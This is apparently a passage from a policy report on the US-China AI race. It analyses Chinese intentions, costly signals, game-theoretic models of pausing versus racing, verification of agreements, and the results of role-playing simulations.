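
Amodei's essay gave Chinese readers some grounds to suspect that America planned to slow China down first so that it could then safely slow down itself. He argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to the Korean outlet OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, he reasoned that the United States could safely slow down only by as much as its lead over China, so he also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and unauthorised distillation.

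The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The essay appeared days after the American security agencies' accusations of distillation. China's commerce ministry responded to the accusations that distillation was common practice and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". But the ministry also said it was willing to hold talks on AI, and OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects less to a limit on the pace of AI development than to American companies setting it.

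Chinese scholars make a milder version of the complaint. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays that came out of Tsinghua University's long-running unofficial talks with American experts. In it, Xiao Qian writes that the language of "winning the AI race" dominates American policy debate, and that Washington increasingly justifies export controls and investment limits on national security grounds. She describes experts on both sides as having similar worries about cyber attacks and biological weapons, and doesn't conclude that the risks are a pretext. She proposes joint discussions on how to test models.

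Qi Haotian, writing about military AI in the same collection, is gloomier. Each side fears falling behind, so each new deployment by one leads the other to spend as much or more. This is Jervis's security dilemma, but Qi thinks the AI case is worse because both sides hope to use the technology to change the balance in their favour, rather than merely keep what they have. If he is right, the two governments could still compete even if they completely reassured each other about their fears.

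The suspicion is partly justified. Chip controls hold back Chinese AI whatever the motive, and American officials openly say they want to stay ahead. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended limits on advanced chips to a House committee. He also backed more open American models, which he thought would make Chinese ones less attractive to users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026).

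The containment theory, however, has a serious problem as an account of the American government's plan. A government using AI safety as a cover for containment would promote safety rules and press China to sign them. Trump instead calls the danger a hoax and opposes global rules. He also needs no pretext for restricting chips, because he says publicly that he wants to beat China.

Some Americans distrust Amodei too. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, said the call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Global Times and Sacks both think Anthropic is looking after its own interests, but they disagree about who would suffer. Even if they are right about the motive, a mutual limit could make both countries safer.

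### Racing to AGI or spreading AI through the economy

The American case for racing usually assumes that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across most fields as people do. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), however, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race to superintelligence was largely an American story, that Chinese policy showed little sign of such a goal, and that people who believed in the race could bring it about.

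Much of the published Chinese record supports him. The AI Plus targets concern adoption, and Xi's speech focused on factories, household devices and upgrading old industries. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He contrasts an American "model-centric" path, in which a few companies push for breakthroughs, with a Chinese path that treats general AI as infrastructure, like a power grid. He thinks the Chinese path is steadier but takes more effort to coordinate and makes breakthroughs harder to predict.

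Lu's claim about the documents needs a qualification. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. Depending on the translation, the instruction reads as an AGI policy or as a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

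Chinese companies are much less ambiguous about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was his company's primary aim, and Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. People who think China is racing can fairly ask why they should trust the wording of a State Council document over these companies' statements.

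State spending doesn't settle whether China intends to race. The national AI investment fund that Beijing set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba plans to spend. A larger state fund, with 344 billion yuan, supports the chip industry, but China would want its own chips whether or not it intended to race. The chips that Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle don't settle the question either, because outsiders can't see how the companies divide them between training models and serving customers.

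A country that is behind in AI can gain a lot by giving its models away, so China's open-weight releases are not strong evidence that it isn't racing. They are often cited as such because a state seeking a decisive lead would be unlikely to give away its best models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in DigiChina's round table that free Chinese models offer a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. OhmyNews cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, showing that developers there used Chinese models more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September 2026. Beijing could support open weights for commercial reasons and withdraw that support once a Chinese model took the lead.

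The two theories may also describe the same strategy. In a 2025 report on the city of Wuhan for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou argued that putting AI into factories, streets and public services is itself a Chinese route to AGI, because the systems learn from the real world. On that view, the AI Plus targets are evidence that China is racing to AGI by a different route. A weakness of this argument is that almost any use of AI could count as a step towards AGI, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

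The public evidence suggests that China's leading companies want AGI, while its government has so far put most of its visible effort into using AI and making its own chips. The evidence doesn't show a state crash programme, although a secret one would leave few public traces. It is also a poor guide to what Beijing would do later. Xiaomeng Lu observes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of frontier models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and gave it more attention as the models approached the frontier. The leaders' interest in AGI could grow in the same way.

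### Common errors in judging intent

Analysts who lack evidence about a rival's thinking tend to assume that the rival thinks as they do. This error, known as mirror-imaging, misled American intelligence agencies in 1962. On 19 September they judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, mainly because the risk looked too great to them, but the first missiles had already arrived. An American who thinks that AGI would decide the balance of power may likewise assume that Xi thinks so too. A Chinese official used to a government that coordinates its companies may assume that Washington coordinates Anthropic.

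An analyst who asks what "China" or "the United States" intends may be asking about a decision that nobody has made yet. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes both governments as collections of agencies with overlapping powers. No single agency in either country has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The paper recounts that in April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of CAISI four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic.

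Americans can make the same mistake about Chinese companies. Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with Xi's conference. Any company with a new product might choose a week when the world's technology press was in Shanghai, so the timing need not reflect state planning, even if it looks that way. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of treating companies as wholly independent. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and either government could take over a private project it came to see as decisive. Alibaba's aims are therefore weak evidence of Beijing's present intentions, but better evidence of what Beijing could use if it decided to race.

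Statements are also a poor guide to plans. Despite Trump's "hoax" remark, an executive order his administration issued in June 2026 set up a classified process for judging models' cyber capabilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The scheme is voluntary, but it suggests that the administration sees some risk. In Shenzhen, on the same day he denounced global rules, Trump told Xi that he wanted cooperation on super intelligence, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's statements need the same caution. Xiaomeng Lu notes that although Xi talks about control, China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

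Military planners prepare for the worst case because the consequences of being caught unready are so severe. This becomes dangerous when leaders treat the worst case as a forecast and look for evidence of it. In the early 1980s, the Soviet leadership feared a surprise nuclear attack and ordered its intelligence officers abroad to watch for signs of one, such as lights burning late in Western ministries. Some officers sent in reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then seemed to confirm the fear. An American office ordered to find a secret Chinese AGI programme could likewise report many large data centres as evidence, whether or not the programme existed.

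### Cheap and costly signals

To show that it isn't racing, a government has to do something that a racing government would be unwilling to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). For Kydd, trusting a state means believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In this report's terms, such a state ranks the outcomes as in the trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma. A promise of goodwill is little evidence of this, because a state of either kind can make one. A costly signal is stronger evidence because it is a step that a trustworthy state would accept but that would be too dangerous for a state bent on exploiting others. Mikhail Gorbachev sent one in December 1988 when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

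Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much difference the cost makes. Suppose Washington is initially 70 per cent confident that China is racing. If a share *a* of racing states and a share *b* of non-racing states would send a given signal, Washington's confidence after seeing it should be 0.7*a* / (0.7*a* + 0.3*b*). The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these shares.

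| What the rival does | Racers who would do it | Non-racers who would do it | Belief that the rival is racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it wants safe AI under human control | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Makes no such statement | 20% | 10% | 82% |
| Accepts inspectors | 10% | 60% | 28% |
| Refuses inspectors | 90% | 40% | 84% |

The statement barely changes Washington's estimate, because most racers would make it too. Silence would change it more, since a government that won't claim to want safety is unusual. Accepting inspectors has a large effect because non-racers are six times as likely as racers to do it. In the earlier example of a cap on training runs, Washington needed to be more than two-thirds sure that China would comply. If a state that isn't racing would keep to the cap and a racing one wouldn't, accepting inspectors raises Washington's confidence in compliance to 72 per cent, just enough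 to sign, while the statement leaves it at 33 per cent.

Repeating a signal that is easy to send doesn't help much, because a racing government that is willing to say once that it wants safe AI will say it ten times. If ten such statements were independent evidence, they would together lower the estimated probability that the rival intends to race from 70 to 42 per cent. Because they aren't independent, the last nine add almost nothing.

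The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. An official who is 95 per cent sure that China is racing would still be 76 per cent sure after China accepted inspectors. One who treats the worst case as certain would stay certain, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a belief of 100 per cent.

A signal is also weaker evidence when a racer could easily fake it. If China could let inspectors into its known data centres while it trained a model in a hidden one, racers would be much more willing to accept inspections. If 40 per cent of racers would accept instead of 10 per cent, an acceptance would lower the estimated probability that China intends to race only to 61 per cent.

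Neither country has yet sent the other a signal about frontier AI that clearly passes this test. China's open-weight releases give away valuable work, but a follower hoping to win customers would publish its models whether or not it meant to race later. Schaefer expects tighter Chinese rules on model releases, which would put China at some disadvantage by slowing its developers. But Arcesati warns that reported plans to restrict foreign access to Chinese models could reflect a wish to protect Chinese know-how as easily as concern about safety. In the United States, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its staff. This may burden the company, but Beijing can learn little from it about the US government, which often quarrels with Anthropic.

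An honest state may also refuse to send a costly signal because it would give up too much. In the table, 40 per cent of non-racers refuse inspection, perhaps because inspectors could learn military or commercial secrets. Suppose a new method of inspection exposed so little that 90 per cent of non-racers accepted it, while only 10 per cent of racers still did. Washington's estimate of the probability that China was racing would then fall to 21 per cent if China accepted and rise to 95 per cent if it refused.

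## Models of when racing or restraint is rational

A government that has estimated how likely its rival is to hold back still has to decide whether that is likely enough to justify pausing. Game theorists use four letters for the value of each outcome to a state: R if both sides pause, T if it races while the other pauses, P if both race, and S if it pauses while the other races. In a trust dilemma, R is larger than T and P is larger than S.

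If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S and racing is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Pausing is at least as good as racing when

*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Suppose R is 10, T is 8, P is 3 and S is 0. A state that wrongly trusts its rival loses 3 points, and one that wrongly suspects it loses 2. The threshold is 3/(2 + 3), so the state should pause if it is at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will. The earlier example of a cap on training runs used the same scores except that a mutual race was worth 4, which put the threshold at two-thirds.

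A more dangerous race doesn't always make restraint easier. Suppose Washington learns that AI built in a hurry is more likely to escape control, and cuts the value it places on a mutual race from 3 to 1. If nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. But an American pause wouldn't protect Americans from a Chinese system that escaped control, so the value of pausing alone falls too. If that value also falls by 2 points, the threshold returns to 60 per cent. The danger then makes restraint easier only if it also lowers T, the value to Washington of racing while China pauses. If T also falls from 8 to 6, the threshold drops to 43 per cent.

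### Models with and without a catastrophe

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Most of their paper is about how people can check the work of AI systems, and it deals with rivalry between states in a few paragraphs. They assume that a state values its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's:

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

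The weight ψ measures the rivalry. Work on safety slows the growth of capability, so each state cuts it to the minimum.

For example, if a state gains 1 unit of capability by pausing and 2 by racing, and ψ is 1.5, each state scores −0.5 when both pause and −1 when both race. A state that races alone scores 0.5, and one that pauses alone scores −2. These scores rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma.

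But the formula doesn't always produce a dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1, so both prefer the race. With these numbers, they would prefer mutual restraint only if ψ were above 1, meaning that each minds its rival's gain more than it values an equal gain of its own. The choice to race doesn't depend on ψ, because a state's decision adds one unit to its own score without changing its rival's capability.

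States always race in this model because their scores include no penalty for a catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that a state sees domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) as a future one. Many officials may think this way, but the model is not evidence that they are right, because it omits the danger that would give them a reason to stop.

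*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, extends a series of race models to include risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues credit another RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, with covering both games in a single model. That model accounts for the returns a state earns before AGI arrives and the state's beliefs about the costs and timing.

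Katzke and Futerman focus on how a race could end in catastrophe. They grant the racers' assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, which would require a leap in capability too fast for others to match and a way to defeat a nuclear deterrent. But a leap that fast would also leave its makers little time to work out how to control the system. If they did control it, a small group would have a decisive advantage over its own country as well as foreign ones, so American democracy could end even if the United States won the race.

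Their illustrative scores are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for pausing alone. Their printed table swaps the last two, which would make pausing best whatever the rival did and contradict their text. With the scores as given here, the threshold is only one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough to justify pausing.

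A different example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States pauses. A state that cares only about its own survival and independence regards a Chinese victory and a loss of control as equally bad. Racing therefore carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for pausing, so the state races. It would pause only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build the system.

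Katzke and Futerman turn the second example into a trust dilemma by adding the risks of war and of political breakdown at home. If these risks raised the chance of disaster from racing to 50 per cent, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. A reader who accepts their estimate of the risk of losing control but doubts that a race would lead to war has much less reason to accept their conclusion. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers test this kind of disagreement with sliders for the probability of doom and other estimates.

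### Four variables and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before self-interested states paused. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses, and the result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
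- The cost of uncontrolled AI is measured against the value of winning safely, and can be many times larger.
- Technological uncertainty determines how much a lead in capability improves a state's chance of winning.

A safe win scores 1, a safe loss scores 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe scores the negative of the cost of uncontrolled AI. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss means domination by a rival and scores 0. With a cost of 2, the drop from domination to catastrophe is then twice as large as the drop from victory to domination.

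If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty. A state that races advances faster than one that pauses, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a risk it avoids if it pauses and still wins. When σ is 0.1 and the states are evenly matched, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

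Each state asks whether it would pause if its rival paused, and whether it would pause even if its rival raced. The answers lead to one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Low cost of catastrophe, especially between close rivals |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Moderate to high cost, close rivals |
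| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Moderate cost, clear lead |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Very high cost |

Roussel and colleagues plot three cases. For evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of uncontrolled AI:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
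|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two is the Trust world, where a state pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. In the first row, it has to be 79 per cent sure if the harm from a catastrophe is twice the value of a safe win, but only 20 per cent sure if the harm is five times that value.

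This changes if one state has a clear lead. Suppose the cost is still 2, but the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader will pause whatever the follower does. If the follower also pauses, it has only a 12 per cent chance of winning. Racing against a paused leader raises that to 38 per cent, so the follower races. It would pause only if the cost were above 3.6. In this model, evidence that the leader has paused doesn't give the follower a reason to pause too.

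### What the result depends on

The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. This affiliation is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions, because the authors had to choose them. It doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

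One assumption is that a state can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues defend it on the grounds that governments make coarse choices. But a government could also announce a pause and still take small risks to gain speed. In the first row of the table, with a cost of 2, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each state. Racing at the full 15 per cent risk is worth 0.45, so neither wants to race. Accepting a 5 per cent risk for a smaller gain in speed is worth 0.53, so both would want to cheat a little. If states can choose any level of risk, mutual restraint is stable only when the cost is at least 4, not 1.6, which removes a large part of the region where the model predicts a possible moratorium.

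The 15 per cent risk is a judgment based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. Median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5 per cent, while respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

In the model, this risk also determines how much faster a state advances by racing. With a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds in the first row become 2.9 and 5.2, and with a 30 per cent risk they become 0.6 and 21. The higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes pausing alone much less attractive, because a rival that accepts more danger also gets much further ahead. Real developers might take a large risk for little extra speed, in which case the model overstates the temptation to race. It also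 assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which understates that temptation.

The word "moratorium" is also misleading. In the formulas, a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence and winning, only more safely. That is closer to a slow race than to the prohibition the Future of Life Institute wants. A prohibition could change who would cheat. In the example with a clear lead, the follower expects 0.12 from a mutual pause and 0.21 from racing alone, so it would cheat. If a permanent ban instead gave each state 0.5, the follower would comply, but the leader would break the ban because it expects 0.53 from racing alone.

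The uncertainty variable has a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas, so the variable actually measures how often luck overturns a lead. A state that doubted superintelligence was possible would expect less from winning and have less to fear from losing.

According to a footnote in the paper, a moratorium could be in both states' interest and still fail because they have no way to verify it. The lack of verification is a serious obstacle in the Trust world, where each state pauses only if it believes the other will. In the Preemption world, verification would not help, because each state would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

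Finally, Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to warnings from leading researchers, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration signed by 28 countries, and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. It shows that more people think a disaster is possible, but not that any government considers the harm of a disaster to be twice the benefit of preventing a rival's victory. Trump's description of the warnings as a hoax suggests that at least one important government does not. The model also assumes that a disaster would be equally bad for both states, so it can't represent disagreement between Washington and Beijing about the danger.

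### How much the winner would gain

Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which evenly matched states can pause together, from 1.6 to 0.8. Whether racing is rational therefore depends partly on how much the winner would gain.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reviews arguments for and against the view that superintelligence would give the winner of the race a decisive advantage. Proponents think that superintelligence might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The winner could then threaten its rival without fearing retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the rival could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics point out that a brilliant weapon design still has to go through procurement and production.

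In their 2025 paper *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers, partly because spies could quickly pass on what it had built. The suspected copying of American models by Chinese companies makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because rivals would get a stolen model only after some delay. A seven-month lead would be decisive if the leader could disarm its rival in six months, but much less useful if that took five years. Dung also co-wrote *Triple Risk* and the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so the three papers' agreement on this subject doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

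The winner's advantage and the cost of uncontrolled AI probably rise and fall together, although Roussel and colleagues vary them separately. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden leap in capability would both favour the first state to make it and leave little time to control the result. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up and engineers have time to fix problems. A government persuaded that progress will be gradual might lower its estimate of the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 and of the cost from 2 to 0.7. It would then move from the Trust world to the Preemption world and be more inclined to race, because it would fear uncontrolled AI less.

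Fear of losing can also outweigh a large risk of catastrophe. *Triple Risk* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. Suppose a government in Roussel and colleagues' model believes that the winner takes everything, and that it is certain to win if it races and lose if it doesn't. It would accept the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe unless the harm from catastrophe was more than 5.7 times the value of victory.

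How long the race lasts also matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Developers who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, the result depends on the developers' speed and the risk of a setback. For developers who go 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety, the model gives these results:

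| Chance of a setback | What is best for the group | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignoring safety | Ignore safety |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Ignore safety |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Develop safely |

Regulation helps in the middle row but makes the group worse off in the top row. The 15 per cent risk that might lead two states to pause in Roussel and colleagues' model would be worth taking in Han and colleagues' model. The results differ because Han and colleagues limit a developer's loss to what it would have gained, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than that.

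In Han and colleagues' simulation, safe developers generally do better when the final prize is far away, as do developers who start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. This kind of retaliation does little to prevent unsafe development in a short race with a huge prize, because the race ends before it has much effect. An agreement that relies on the threat of later punishment is therefore weaker if one side expects to win permanently within a few years. But simulated developers who copy one another's strategies only loosely resemble two governments that may make the decision only once.

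### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known formal model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out its mathematics. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that destroys all the value of the technology. A team's enmity *e* is how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with disaster, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as disaster).

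If both teams know each other's capability, the size of the lead limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will not try to overtake only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. If it rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

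Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Solving the model for two teams gives these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
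| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In all three rows, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a small cut in safety then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. If two teams know that they are nearly level, the same cut could decide the race, so each keeps undercutting the other until little safety is left. But full knowledge also lets a team with a large lead choose complete safety. This is why, in the second row, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

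For governments, this means that a more accurate estimate of the capability gap could do harm if it showed a close race. An American report that China was nine months behind might reassure the US government, while a report of a two-month lag might lead it to shorten safety tests.

Knowing who is ahead can also undermine a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. In the example with a clear lead and a cost of 2, the follower races. If the two states knew how large the gap was but not which of them was ahead, a mutual pause would be stable, and each would pause if it saw even a small chance that the other would. Roussel and colleagues suspect that more uncertainty about the gap would help a moratorium. They also cite a 2024 model of technology races by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager as further support for the claim that a smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier.

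The conclusion that information is dangerous assumes that the teams can't make an agreement. Bova and colleagues keep the rest of the model but let developers sign a contract in which the winner gives away a large share of its profits. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. They find that developers who know everyone's capability can often agree to a wider range of contracts than developers who know nothing. So information that encourages rivals to cut corners when they can't make an agreement can also help them reach one. Bova and colleagues assume that the contract takes effect only if everyone signs and that the winner then keeps its promise. The second assumption is harder to justify for a state with a decisive military advantage.

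Knowing how advanced a rival is also has a different effect from knowing what it is doing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can know its rival's capability but must choose its own safety level without seeing the rival's. In a trust dilemma, a state needs proof that its rival has paused before it will pause too. The ideal monitoring system would show Washington that China was keeping to a limit without showing how close China was to overtaking the United States.

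### What happens when people play the game

Role-playing games let people try moves that formal models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise in which players take the parts of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Each player tries to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

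Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. When players raced, they usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it on companies, by nationalising them or partnering with them. Even after players agreed to slow down, deception was common and they struggled to trust one another.

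Some of these results don't fit the formal models. Two or more teams often finished at about the same time, but the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues both have a single winner. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves in all the games. None of the models above includes such theft, which would shrink the winner's advantage and give the follower another way to catch up. The company players tended to emphasise safety when they talked to governments but give it less priority in private, so a government that wanted to pause might not have known what its own companies were doing.

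The facilitators say the games made them more worried about a military conflict over AI. They also came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. In the models' terms, such a guarantee would reduce the winner's advantage because the loser would keep its own government.

The games can't show how likely any of this is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on what three facilitators recalled in interviews, not on a count of how each game ended. The designers wrote the rules that decide how fast AI improves and what it can do, and one of their aims was to make players more aware of catastrophic risk. A player who orders an attack on a data centre doesn't have to live through the war that follows. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic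 president and a Republican one, so players' portrayals of Chinese leaders were probably no more accurate.

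## How much verification an agreement needs and what it costs in secrecy

No inspection system would catch every breach of an AI agreement, but governments have signed arms control treaties without expecting one to. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the definition of "effective" verification that Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator, gave at the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. Under that definition, the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition in 1992 and added that inspectors should also notice patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk.

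A laboratory that exceeded a cap on training runs by 2 per cent would break the agreement without changing much, while a secret project with 100,000 chips might change a great deal. Governments therefore need to judge which violations matter before deciding how much inspection to demand, and they may not agree even among themselves. According to the foreword to a 1985 book on verification by Krass, arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. An official who would rather race can hold up an agreement by repeatedly demanding more inspection.

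People can also disagree about a violation's importance even when they know the facts. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, claimed that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and gave the new SS-25 missile as a leading example. Hafemeister, who worked for the Senate committee that examined the treaties, agrees that the SS-25 was a violation. But he thinks the most notorious breach, a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, would hardly have helped the Soviet Union shoot down American missiles.

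### When cheating stops paying

Detection can deter a state from cheating as well as reassure its rival. Suppose a state scores 8 for racing while its rival holds back, 6 for mutual restraint and 3 for a mutual race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the state would cheat if it were sure to get away with it. If the Verifier has a chance *d* of catching it, and the rival then races too, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)T + *d*P. Compliance is worth R, so cheating stops paying when

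*d* > (T − R) / (T − P)

With these scores, the threshold is 40 per cent. In a trust dilemma, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so inspectors have to reassure each side but don't have to deter it.

The formula assumes that a cheater loses everything it gained once the Verifier catches it, and that the other government always responds. If the cheater keeps a head start worth 2 points, a mutual race is worth 5 to it instead of 3, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. If the other government responds only half the time, the Verifier must catch 80 per cent of cheaters to deter them. If it responds less than 40 per cent of the time, even perfect detection isn't enough.

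Critics of arms control think agreements are weakest in how countries respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A country that believes this and plans to cheat will worry less about being caught by inspectors.

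False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a race through a mistaken accusation, compliance is worth 5.7 instead of 6, and the threshold rises to 46 per cent. Such mistakes happen. Hafemeister recalls that in 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably tested nuclear weapons above an agreed size, and President Reagan sided with the accusers. Measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988, and a better allowance for its geology, led the United States to drop the charge in 1990.

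Finally, a rival is deterred only by its own estimate of *d*, so a secret intelligence source that would catch every violation has no deterrent effect if the rival doesn't know about it.

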